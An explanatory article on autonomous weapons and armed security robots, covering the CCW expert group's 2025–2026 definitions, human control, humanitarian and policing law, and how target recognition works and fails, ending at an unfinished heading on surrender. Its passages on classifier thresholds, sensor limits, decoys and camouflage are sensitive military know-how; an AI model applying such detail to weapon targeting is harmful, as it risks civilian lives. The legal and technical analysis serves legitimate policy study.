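# Target discrimination and human control in autonomous weapons and armed security robots

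## What autonomous weapons and armed security robots are, and what the law requires of them

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980, mostly to shoot down missiles and aircraft. An armed security robot is a fixed or mobile machine that carries a weapon to guard a site, patrol a border or support police. It may be autonomous, or a person may aim and fire its weapon remotely. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the use of these machines in armed conflict, while human rights law, which is much stricter about killing, governs their use in policing.

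The best-known autonomous weapon is probably Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy put into service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted. The international lawyer Aurel Sari writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it performs search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment without operator input. In rough outline, a crew member switches the gun to automatic, and its radar sweeps the air around the ship. *Detecting* means registering an echo that stands out from the background of waves, rain and birds. The computer then measures the object's speed and course. *Classifying* means assigning the object to a category, here "something that moves like an incoming missile". *Identifying* means concluding that the object fits the target profile, the set of sensor readings that the system treats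 as a target. If several objects fit, the computer ranks them by threat and *selects* one. *Engaging* means applying force to it, here by firing the gun. The radar then checks whether the object is still flying.

People on the ship decided what counts as a threat and when to switch the gun on, but nobody picked that missile, which shows why "select" is hard to define. Sari points out that there is no agreed list of the steps involved in selecting a target. Suppose an operator orders a system to find enemy vehicles of a certain type. "Selection" could include the operator's choice of the type, in which case people and machine share it, or it could mean only the machine's later choice of one vehicle over another. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is ever fully automated, and that a definition should therefore be based on who does which part of the work.

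### The definition in the treaty talks

Diplomats have argued over that definition for years in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Their term is "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. The GGE's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 described such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator". The description covered a system even if a person had set the parameters of its targets, or if someone used it only to injure people or damage objects. A last clause allowed some types of system to be excluded later.

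The Group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and paragraph 25 keeps the core of the December text with several changes, which Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The components no longer have to be "functionally integrated"; they need only be "operating together". On Sari's reading, a component counted under the old phrase only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that feeds data to a missile battery did not count, because the battery can fire without it. The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the new phrase means the same thing. Sari doubts this, with good reason. In a network of many sensors and launchers, the set of parts that produces an attack can change from hour to hour, so it is not always possible to say in advance which combination is "the weapon".

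The second change is a heavier stress on capability. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, in den Bosch read the Group's understandings into the record shortly before the adoption. He stated that what matters is what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. The Group had considered and declined proposals to take those into account. Taken at face value, this covers Phalanx, since a gun built to stop missiles can also bring down a crewed aircraft. It also seems to cover a gun whose crew approves every shot, if the gun has an automatic mode they could switch on.

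The adopted text also requires that the system be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Delegates had argued over the word "lethal" throughout the talks. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, records the objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a property of the weapon. In the final week, Panama's delegate added that "lethal" has no legal basis in IHL, which protects civilians from injury as well as death, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea still wanted lethal force in the main sentence. The compromise wording covers a system that can kill even when its users only destroy a truck with it, but appears to exclude a machine that could not kill anyone.

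The change with the largest practical effect is probably that the 2026 drafts exclude systems for which people have already determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Delegates had in mind fire-and-forget weapons, such as a missile that steers itself to a tank the firing crew chose before launch. In his statement for the record, In den Bosch explained that a specific group means a particular formation the attackers have picked out, so a weapon sent against it is excluded. A weapon stays covered if the system determines what to hit within a category of objects.

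Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. Its delegate argued that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have chosen every member of the group. In den Bosch's later statement still used the phrase "specific group of targets". His distinction is easy to apply to four tanks in a field, but much harder to apply to a battalion's vehicles scattered over a district, where the operator has named the group and the machine finds the members.

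The document is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Anews, a Turkish news site, reports that the treaty's review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years but did not settle whether a binding instrument will follow.

### Remote control, advice and the loop

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target and fires, however advanced its autopilot. An autonomous weapon also doesn't need artificial intelligence. Radio Generation's *UN chief calls for ban on autonomous weapons without human control* (2026) reports the United Nations' explanation of both points. Phalanx, whose design dates from the 1970s, is an example of an autonomous weapon that doesn't depend on artificial intelligence.

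Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person to approve, are harder to distinguish from weapons because they perform some of the same tasks. Project Maven, an American programme, detects and labels objects in drone video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data and then alerts analysts. Sari distinguishes these programs from weapons by physical effect, since they produce information and a person must make at least one decision before that information leads to an explosion. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise found that an earlier version of the GGE's text would not cover them.

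In NATO's deliberate targeting process, political leaders first decide which kinds of target commanders may consider. Analysts then locate and describe candidates, reviewers check that each is a lawful objective and that the rules of engagement permit an attack, and commanders rank those that pass. The crew that carries out the attack must confirm that the object it has found is the listed target. Sari finds software in use at every stage, though no existing system automates the whole process. He expects autonomous weapons to take over only the final steps, such as matching an object to a profile. He also concedes that software can reduce the human role to mere confirmation, in which case the distinction between advising on an attack and carrying it out is less clear than the definitions suggest.

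People commonly classify these arrangements by the role a human plays. With a person *in the loop*, the system cannot attack until that person approves the specific attack. With a person *on the loop*, the system attacks by itself while someone supervises and can stop it, as when an officer watches the display of a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. With people *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop an attack after activation, as when a drone keeps searching for targets after losing its radio link. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), these are not agreed legal classes, and real control depends on whether an operator has the means to intervene before the weapon strikes. An officer who has only two seconds to press a stop button is nominally on the loop but has no real control.

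A recent strike shows how hard it can be to place a real weapon in these categories. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India summarises a *New York Times* investigation in which Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. They found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition to pick out the object to hit, probably propane tanks, after operators had directed the drone to the station. If the operators had chosen those tanks, the drone did what a guided missile does, and the exclusion in the GGE text might apply. If they had chosen only the place and left the object to the software, it was an autonomous weapon. Wreckage is poor evidence of which the operators intended, even when it shows what the drone could do.

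### Three duties in armed conflict

The December rolling text places the obligations of international humanitarian law (IHL) on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Each duty below therefore falls on whoever plans, orders or carries out the attack, whatever the weapon does after launch.

*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire at an enemy tank on a road but not at the civilian bus behind it.

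*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An enemy truck carrying rations is a lawful target, but a commander may not destroy it beside a crowded market if the blast would kill dozens of shoppers. No formula exists for weighing military advantage against civilian lives, so someone has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

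*Precautions in attack* are the steps an attacker must take, as far as feasible, to spare civilians. They include verifying the target, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the harm, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what the attacker expected. For instance, a commander who plans to bomb an arms factory waits until the workers have gone home, and cancels the attack if a night shift arrives.

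Autonomy makes all three harder to apply because, as Anews states, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Sari adds that the attacker has to verify the target before assessing proportionality, because the proportionality rule concerns attacks on military objectives. An operator who does not know which truck the weapon will hit cannot weigh the harm to civilians in the market beside it.

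The duty to verify targets is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, and it also binds states outside that treaty as customary law. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of IHL, suggests that operators must complete verification before they launch the weapon, and holds that they may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Sari disagrees about the timing. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and singling out the actual person or object. The last part cannot happen until the weapon has found something, so in his view the duty continues after launch. If he is right, either the machine performs part of a legal duty or a person has to intervene before the shot. The ICRC's view would confine these weapons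 to places where the operator can be confident before launch that everything matching the target profile is a lawful target.

### Why matching a profile is only part of the duty

Target discrimination is the technical task of telling targets from everything else a sensor picks up. It is easily confused with the legal rule of distinction, since both concern hitting the right thing, and for some targets the two nearly coincide. A tank is a military objective by nature, so a system that reliably recognises enemy tanks also does most of what distinction requires. Sari observes that autonomous systems have so far worked mainly against targets of this kind, where civilians are mostly absent.

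Unlike a tank, most things in a war can gain or lose their status as military objectives as their use changes. A house becomes a military objective when soldiers fire from it and may cease to be one when they leave. A lorry may carry shells one day and flour the next, yet the sensor readings can be identical because shape and heat may not reveal how an object is being used. Identifying lawful targets is even harder with people. The law protects a soldier who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, even though he wears the same uniform as he did a minute earlier.

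So every object a system struck could match its target profile, and its user could still break the law because the profile was wrong for that place or time. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when they are in doubt. A classifier typically produces a score, so somebody has to decide which scores leave too much doubt to fire. This is a legal decision, even when an engineer makes it by setting a threshold months before the attack.

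### The stricter rule for policing

Under IHL, a soldier may kill an enemy combatant because of that status alone, without warning and even while the combatant is asleep. Human rights law does not allow police to kill anyone on that basis. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global human rights treaty, forbids arbitrary killing. The standard guide to what this means for police is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a United Nations congress adopted in 1990. Officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and any force must be necessary and in proportion to the danger. They must normally identify themselves and give a warning before they fire, and they may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. The Principles are not a treaty, but courts regularly use them to interpret the right to life.

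Suppose a man climbs the fence of a fuel depot at night and ignores an order to stop. In wartime, a sentry may shoot him if he is an enemy soldier on a sabotage mission. In peacetime, a police officer may not shoot him to save the fuel, but may fire if he raises a gun at someone and nothing milder would stop him. "Proportionality" also has a different meaning in policing. The officer compares the force with the threat this man poses, and there is no military advantage to weigh against a bystander's death.

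Which law applies depends on the situation, not on who owns the machine. An army's sentry gun on a peaceful border comes under the policing standard. Private guards usually have even less authority than police and depend on the ordinary law of self-defence. The GGE's work offers little help here, because it was done under a treaty about armed conflict. When presenting the GGE's report to delegates preparing the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, In den Bosch described its requirement of human control as a means of complying with the "international law applicable in armed conflict". The December draft had referred to international law in general and to IHL in particular.

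An armed security robot's sensors can detect a person inside the perimeter, but the person's presence there is not a lawful ground for lethal force. Whether lethal force is lawful depends on what the person is about to do to someone else, and whether a warning, a locked door or a retreat would be enough. A human guard under attack may also defend her own life, but an attack on a robot alone cannot justify killing the attacker, because the robot has no life to defend.

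## How a machine detects and classifies a target

A sensor produces numbers, such as the strength of a radar echo, the frequency of a radio pulse or the brightness of each point in a picture. Software has to turn those numbers into a category like "incoming missile" or "tank" before a person or a weapon can act on them. Older weapons compare the numbers with a signature that engineers defined in advance. Some newer ones use an image classifier, a program that derives its own criteria from thousands of labelled pictures.

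An autonomous weapon responds to a target profile, and anything that produces matching sensor readings fits that profile. Kayser and Pletsch (2023) illustrate this with a landmine in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX. They don't count a landmine as an autonomous weapon, but it has a sensor (a pressure plate) and a very simple profile, for example any force above ten kilograms. Both a soldier and a child fit that profile. Engineers have spent decades trying to design narrower profiles.

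### Matching a fixed signature

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) traces automatic target recognition to the 1970s. The software checks whether each sensor reading matches an entry in a library of target signatures. The criteria are usually simple, such as shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and sound for a submarine. The software cannot add new signatures to its library once it is in the field.

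Phalanx uses motion as its signature. According to NavWeaps, a naval-history site, the search radar picks up an object at about ten nautical miles, and the computer starts a track, a running record of the object's position, course and speed. The software then applies three tests:

- Is the object coming closer?
- Could it manoeuvre to hit the ship, given its heading and speed?
- Does its speed lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust?

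The computer discards any object that fails one of these tests. It assigns a priority to each object that passes, a second radar locks on at about five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two. The second radar tracks both the bullets and the missile, so the computer can correct the aim until their paths meet. It counts the missile as destroyed when the echo vanishes, or when speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the whole distance in about a minute and the last two miles in little more than ten seconds, which leaves a crew hardly any time to do this by hand.

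None of the three tests establishes what the object is. They work because few harmless things fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. Phalanx doesn't check for the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. SIPRI points out that even on weapons that do, the check can only confirm a friend. An aircraft that gives no reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transmitter.

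Slower targets are harder to classify because fishing boats and civilian helicopters also approach ships. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the current version of the gun has an added electro-optical sensor for use against small fast boats, helicopters and drones. RTX, the manufacturer, says in *Last line of defense* that operators can use the new control stations to identify such a target by eye before the gun engages it.

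NavWeaps records three incidents in which this process went wrong or was not running. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to draw off an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on USS Jarrett, about three miles away in automatic mode, malfunctioned and fired at the cloud. Four rounds hit the Missouri, injuring nobody. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target, but the gun was under manual control and an officer gave the order to fire too early. In the deadliest incident, two Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was in standby mode and not identifying targets.

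The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, uses radar emissions as the target's signature. A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives into it with a warhead. Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew set the area in which it may attack. It flies there by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, then switches on its seeker to search for radar signals. According to SIPRI, such weapons may use pre-programmed rules to rank the sources they find, and turn to a secondary target if the preferred kind is absent. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target.

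Radar transmissions are among the best signatures a weapon can use to identify a target, because air-defence radars transmit in patterns that few civilian devices share. A crew can hide by switching its radar off, but the Harpy NG, a later version of the Harpy, can circle for nine hours and attack when the signal returns. The more serious weakness is that the signal contains no information about what is near the antenna, such as a hospital, so whoever sets the search area has to know what is in it.

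Some missiles compare shapes instead. Operators of the Norwegian NSM and JSM anti-ship missiles use photographs to build silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models of ships, and the missile matches features of these against the image from its infrared camera. Kongsberg, which makes the missiles, claims that the probability of an accidental attack on a civilian ship is close to zero. SIPRI reports this claim but gives no independent test results.

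Fixed signatures have the advantage that their mistakes are predictable. The December 2025 article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that may attack heavy construction vehicles because they match its profile. It argues that this makes particular uses of the weapon unlawful, not the weapon itself, and that even a risky use may be lawful if the armoured targets are important enough and no more discriminating weapon is available. This argument is reasonable for a weapon like the Harpy, but a commander's knowledge that excavators fit the profile only helps if someone also knows whether any will be in the area while the weapon is searching.

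### Learning a target from labelled images

Kayser and Pletsch date template matching to the 1980s. In this method, software searches an image for a stored shape, such as the outline of a fighter jet. Researchers combined it with neural networks in the 1990s, and since the 2010s they have increasingly used deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Machine learning came to weapons later. In 2017 SIPRI still found it used for target recognition only in experimental research, because it was uncertain how a trained system would react to unfamiliar input.

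A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is trained on pictures in which people have marked and labeled the objects. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. After each batch of pictures, the training program compares the answers with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

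After many repetitions the network responds to *features*, patterns in the pixels that help separate one label from another. Early layers typically pick out edges and patches of contrast. Later layers combine these into shapes such as a wheel, a gun barrel or the outline of a vehicle. Nobody chooses the features, and it can be very hard to find out which ones affect the label. If every tank in the training pictures stands on sand, the network may use the sand to identify tanks.

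When the network processes a new picture, it produces a raw value z for each class of object. A common formula, softmax, turns these into scores that add up to one:

score of class k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

Suppose the classes are tank, lorry and tractor, and the raw values are 4, 2 and 1. The scores are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The *threshold* is the score above which the system reports a target. The system reports a target in this picture if the threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 0.9.

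The score of 0.84 means an 84% chance that the object is a tank only if someone has checked the network's scores against real outcomes and adjusted them. Networks can give very high scores to wrong answers. Because the scores must add up to one, a network with only these three classes will divide the full score among them even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. Engineers can add a class for "anything else", but they then need pictures of all the other things the weapon might encounter.

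Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whom Kayser and Pletsch quote, says that performance depends on lots of training data that closely resemble operating conditions. Such data are scarce for war. SIPRI found that militaries often keep their data secret, even from researchers who could use them. Kayser and Pletsch cite reports that foreign companies offered Ukraine free products in exchange for access to combat data, while the Ukrainian government wanted to keep the data for its own industry.

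The amount of training data is a poor guide to its quality. The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, has an algorithm that can lock on to fixed targets without an operator in an emergency, and it was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and question whether that is enough for a weapon likely to kill the people inside a vehicle. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, as they acknowledge, the developers probably selected the frames with care. A set of 800,000 different scenes would be far better for training than the same number of frames from continuous video of the same ten vehicles.

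### Where to set the threshold

In practice the scores of targets and non-targets overlap, so any useful threshold produces some false alarms and some misses. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Engineers describe each threshold by its detection rate, s, which is the share of targets that raise an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of non-targets that do.

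Someone who has to act on an alarm needs to know something else, namely how likely the alarm is to be right. That also depends on p, the share of real targets among everything the system examines:

P(target | alarm) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

The fraction is the proportion of cases that produce a correct alarm divided by the proportion that produce any alarm.

In an invented example, a camera system examines 1,000 people, of whom 10 are attackers, so p is 1%. At a low threshold, it detects 95% of the attackers and raises a false alarm for 2% of everyone else. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alarms (95% of 10) and 19.8 false ones (2% of 990). Only about 32% of the alarms are correct, although both rates look excellent on their own.

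If a higher threshold lowers s to 80% and f to 0.2%, the system produces 8 correct alarms and about 2 false ones. About 80% of its alarms are now correct, but it misses two of the ten attackers.

The share of real targets can matter more than the quality of the classifier. If 500 of the 1,000 people were attackers, 98% of the alarms at the low threshold would be right. If only one were an attacker, the figure would be below 5% with the same software. This largely explains why a crude profile can work for a ship's gun on the open sea while a far more refined one can fail in a city street. A test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets will therefore make a system look much more trustworthy than it will be where targets are rare.

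The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that shooting the wrong person is nine times as bad as missing an attacker. Firing on an alarm then does more good than harm only if the alarm is right more than nine times out of ten, and neither setting achieves that. If the alarm only prompts a guard to look at a screen, 32% may be adequate. In armed conflict, the designer cannot choose just any ratio, because the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The example also assumes that a camera can see who is an attacker, which is a much larger assumption than that it can recognise a tank.

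A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose two sensors each have the low-threshold rates, and the system raises an alarm only when both flag the same person. If their errors are independent, they both flag about 90% of attackers (0.95 × 0.95) and 0.04% of everyone else (0.02 × 0.02), and 96% of the alarms are correct. But the errors are rarely independent. A large, hot, metal harvester may resemble a tank on both radar and infrared. Kayser and Pletsch also object that combining sensors makes it harder for the user to understand which characteristics will trigger an attack.

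Checking several images has the same limitation. A video camera takes dozens of pictures a second, and the software can wait until several in a row give the same result. This removes random errors, but a harvester that resembles a tank in one frame will probably resemble one in the next.

### Distance, weather, cover and deception

The two rates describe a system's performance under the conditions of the test. They change with distance because a target farther away covers fewer pixels. In a 1,920-pixel-wide picture from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a seven-metre tank seen from the side is about 116 pixels long at 100 metres. At one kilometre it is about 12 pixels long, and a standing person is less than one pixel wide. A zoom lens restores the detail but shows a smaller area, so the search takes longer.

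A camera's detection range is a poor guide to the distance at which it can recognise a target. Kayser and Pletsch mention a Chinese Rainbow-4 drone whose daylight camera is said to detect targets at 20 kilometres. To detect a target, the system only has to register that an object is there. The drone may have to fly much closer before the picture is detailed enough to distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one.

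Partial cover can hide the features that distinguish a vehicle. A hedge in front of its tracks, for example, may leave only a box-like upper part visible, which many vehicles share. Fog and rain reduce contrast, and an infrared camera can't pick out a vehicle when the ground around it is equally warm. If the network has learned the background along with the object, it is less reliable on new terrain, even in clear weather.

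Militaries and manufacturers publish little about how large these losses are. A 2011 review by J. Ratches, which SIPRI cites, found that target recognition was reliable in good weather against an uncluttered background, but that false detections rose significantly as the weather worsened and the background became more cluttered. That result predates most of the progress in deep learning, so it would be wrong to apply it directly to a drone built in 2026. Bad weather and cluttered backgrounds still cause errors, however, and the scarcity of public evidence is also a problem. In February 2026, Wood and colleagues were still discussing the Korean missile's reliability based on the number of frames used to train it.

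Even modest losses in accuracy can undo the benefit of a strict threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fog lowers the detection rate in the example of the 1,000 people from 80% to 60% and raises the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 1%. The system then produces 6 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 80% to 38%, even though the threshold is unchanged.

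An overall accuracy figure can also hide large differences between groups. Kayser and Pletsch cite research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on commercial face-analysis programs, which had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for white men. A weapon's classifier can have the same problem with any class that is rare in its training pictures, such as an unusual local tractor.

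An enemy will also try to cause errors. Camouflage produces misses by making a target resemble its surroundings, while decoys produce false alarms by imitating a target. Kayser and Pletsch describe a test in which a recognition system failed to detect marines who hid or moved in unusual ways. A human guard would presumably have found their behaviour suspicious, but it didn't match the patterns the system associated with a person. Researchers have also shown that small deliberate changes to an image can mislead a classifier even when they would not fool a human.

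Good decoys are hard to defeat by adjusting the detection threshold. If an area contains 10 real tanks and 40 decoys that produce the same scores, 80% of the alarms will be wrong at any threshold. The attacker needs different information, such as data from a sensor the decoy was not built to deceive. Striking a decoy usually only wastes a weapon. The consequences are worse if the attacker tries to counter decoys in a way that accepts weaker matches, because civilian vehicles may then fit the target profile too.

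### The last phase of flight in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have depended on a pilot who steers by video. The radio link is weakest near the target, where hills or buildings block the signal and enemy jammers are close. Developers on both sides have therefore added software that can take over for the final approach, which they call terminal guidance or "last mile" autonomy.

In the simplest version, the pilot marks an object on the screen. The software stores that part of the picture, looks for the most similar part in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. Such a tracker doesn't need to classify the object, so it will follow a bus as well as a tank. It can also jump to a neighbouring object that looks similar or lose the target in smoke. More elaborate software contains a classifier and can search the picture for anything that scores highly as a particular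 type of target, such as an armoured vehicle.

A drone that only follows a target the pilot marked is close to a guided missile, but one that searches for a vehicle after its link fails may count as an autonomous weapon. Wood and colleagues apply the term "last mile" autonomy both to weapons that make the final selection within limits people have set and to weapons that continue by themselves only if they lose contact. They expect reliability to be the main problem, because the search is short and people have already made most of the other decisions. That seems right for a drone locked onto one marked vehicle, but less so for one that loses its first target and looks for a new one in a town.

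Physical evidence shows that some of these drones have the necessary computing power. Kayser and Pletsch report that in early 2023 Ukrainian forces captured a Russian Lancet loitering munition containing an Nvidia Jetson TX2 processor. Alexander Nedergaard, an AI scientist they consulted, considered the chip a strong sign of advanced onboard image processing. He added that it would also suit navigation, and that its presence did not make the Lancet an autonomous weapon. The Nvidia computer in the drone that struck the Zaporizhzhia petrol station likewise does not establish that the drone was autonomous.

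Most other public information comes from people who make the systems. The Ukrainian company TAF Drones claims that its "Last Mile module" allows precise targeting when communication fails, under electronic attack or against a moving target. Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, offers a similar product. Engineers who volunteered for the Ukrainian drone group Aerorozvidka claimed that their software was far better than a human operator at spotting vehicles. To check such claims, an independent tester would have to record how often the drone hit the object the pilot had marked, how often it hit something else, and how strong the jamming was. Governments at war have little reason to publish such data. When a journalist asked Ukraine's minister of digital transformation whether the country had technology that could find and attack targets without human control, he said the answer would come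 after victory.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous alleged use of an autonomous weapon against people took place in Libya in 2020, when the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord was fighting the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that the government's side had pursued Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops with armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering weapons. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish four-rotor drone that dives into its target and explodes. According to the Panel, the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

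The passage names remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons together and doesn't attribute any particular strike to the Kargu-2. It describes the drones' programming rather than what happened in an attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal commentary, accordingly wrote of a "possible" use and noted that the Panel had not said for certain that such systems killed anyone. Many readers nevertheless took the passage as the first report of a machine choosing to kill a person.

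Part of the confusion probably comes from one ambiguous sentence. According to a press account that the ICRC reprints in its casebook, Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drone attacks. In the Panel's text, those words directly follow a mention of the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air-defence system that Haftar's side used, and the sentence continues "even when used in a passive electro-optical role". Only equipment can be used in that role, so the "casualties" were almost certainly destroyed Pantsirs. The sentence is not evidence that soldiers died in the same attacks, though they may well have.

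Statements by STM, the manufacturer of the Kargu-2, don't establish how the drone found its targets. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 "purports" to use machine learning and real-time image processing. PAX's *Slippery Slope* (2021) quotes STM as saying that the Kargu can "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". After the UN report appeared, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

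Both company statements can be true if the drone flies itself to coordinates a person has entered and its operator then decides whether to attack. It would then be a guided weapon with a good autopilot. The Panel, however, said the systems had a "fire, forget and find" capability, and "find" implies that the munition searches for a target after launch. An investigator would need the drone's software settings or a flight log from one of the attacks to decide between these accounts.

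## Telling combatants, civilians and people who surrender apart

A tank is a military objective by its nature, and its shape identifies it as a tank. A person is a lawful target because he belongs to an armed force or because of what he is doing at that moment, and he can regain protection within seconds. Sensors can measure heat, reflected light and movement but not membership or intention, so someone has to infer a person's legal status from indirect signs. Even a perfect picture of a man with a rifle does not show whether he is an enemy soldier, a policeman, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier about to surrender.

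In a 2020 article on whether autonomous weapons can comply with the rule of distinction, the legal scholar Elliot Winter divides the task into observing, recognising and judging. For example, a camera observes a man, and software may recognise a person and a rifle. The remaining step is to judge whether he is taking part in the fighting.

### Uniforms, weapons, fighting and wounds

A uniform is the sign of a person's status most comparable to a tank's shape. To detect one, a system has to pick out colours, a camouflage pattern and insignia on a body that may be muddy or half hidden. With the camera described earlier, a person at 100 metres is about eight pixels wide, and a ten-centimetre-high armlet with the red cross of an army medic would be less than two pixels high. The law protects medics and chaplains even though they otherwise dress as soldiers. The system would therefore have to infer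 that the wearer of a uniform belongs to the enemy's forces, has no protected role and is still fighting.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, the military ethicist Nathan Wood replies to critics who doubt that machines can make these distinctions. He argues that where armies wear distinctive dress, a weapon only has to match clothing to an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier in the same position would. He believes machines already can, but he cites only a 2016 think-tank report and Winter's article in support and gives no error rates. He also concedes that some fighters wear civilian clothes, either to hide or because they have no uniforms.

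A carried weapon is a second clue, and a machine might detect it without a clear image. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) sketches a possible rule under which the system would count as an enemy soldier any human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But an armed police officer also fits this profile, as does a soldier who has just laid his rifle at his feet.

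In many civil wars, civilians carry the same rifles as the fighters to protect themselves, so a visible rifle isn't enough to identify someone as a fighter. Additional Protocol I requires fighters who can't otherwise distinguish themselves from civilians to carry their arms openly during an engagement and while the enemy can see them preparing for it, but civilians can carry arms openly too.

Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Some of this conduct, such as firing at soldiers, is visible. Wood lists other conduct that can qualify but is much harder to see: acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to a combat unit or laying an improvised bomb. A camera can detect a man holding a phone, but whether he is directing mortar fire depends on what he is saying and to whom.

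For conflicts without uniforms, Wood proposes treating everyone as a civilian until conclusive evidence shows that they are participating. The machine would check whether a person is armed and whether he is pointing the weapon at friendly troops or protected people. It would ignore the lookout and the man on the phone, missing many participants to avoid mistaking civilians for them. That is a sensible trade, but the rule still requires more than recognising objects. A householder who points a shotgun at soldiers breaking down his door at night may think they are robbers. If two strangers are pointing rifles at each other, the machine has to determine which of them is the attacker.

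The system also has to detect when participation ends. A villager who fires at a patrol and then goes home is generally protected again once he has stopped taking part. But if he has a continuous combat role in an organised armed group, the other side may attack him at any time, even at home, and he may look exactly the same in both cases.

Wounded soldiers are also hard to classify, because being wounded isn't enough to make them hors de combat. As Wood points out, the law protects those whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, but a soldier who keeps firing with a shattered leg remains a lawful target. A thermal camera can detect that a body is lying still, but the person may be unconscious, hiding or taking aim.

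The treaty forbids attacks on anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, and what an attacker should recognise depends on what he can know. A tribunal established this principle after the Second World War in the Hostages Case, when it judged commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Soldiers clearing a trench may hear a wounded man scream, while the pilot of a fast aircraft cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, arguing that what their users must recognise depends on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting.

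On its own, this would reward armies for building weapons with poor sensing. Wood's account contains two safeguards against that. Attackers must find out a person's status as far as they can, and the treaty forbids them to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. He infers that an autonomous weapon needs at least a minimal ability to recognise incapacitated people, unless its users deploy it in a way that prevents it from attacking them, such as for a single strike. A drone that returns to a trench and fires at every warm body it detects would not meet this requirement.

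### Sparrow on surrender

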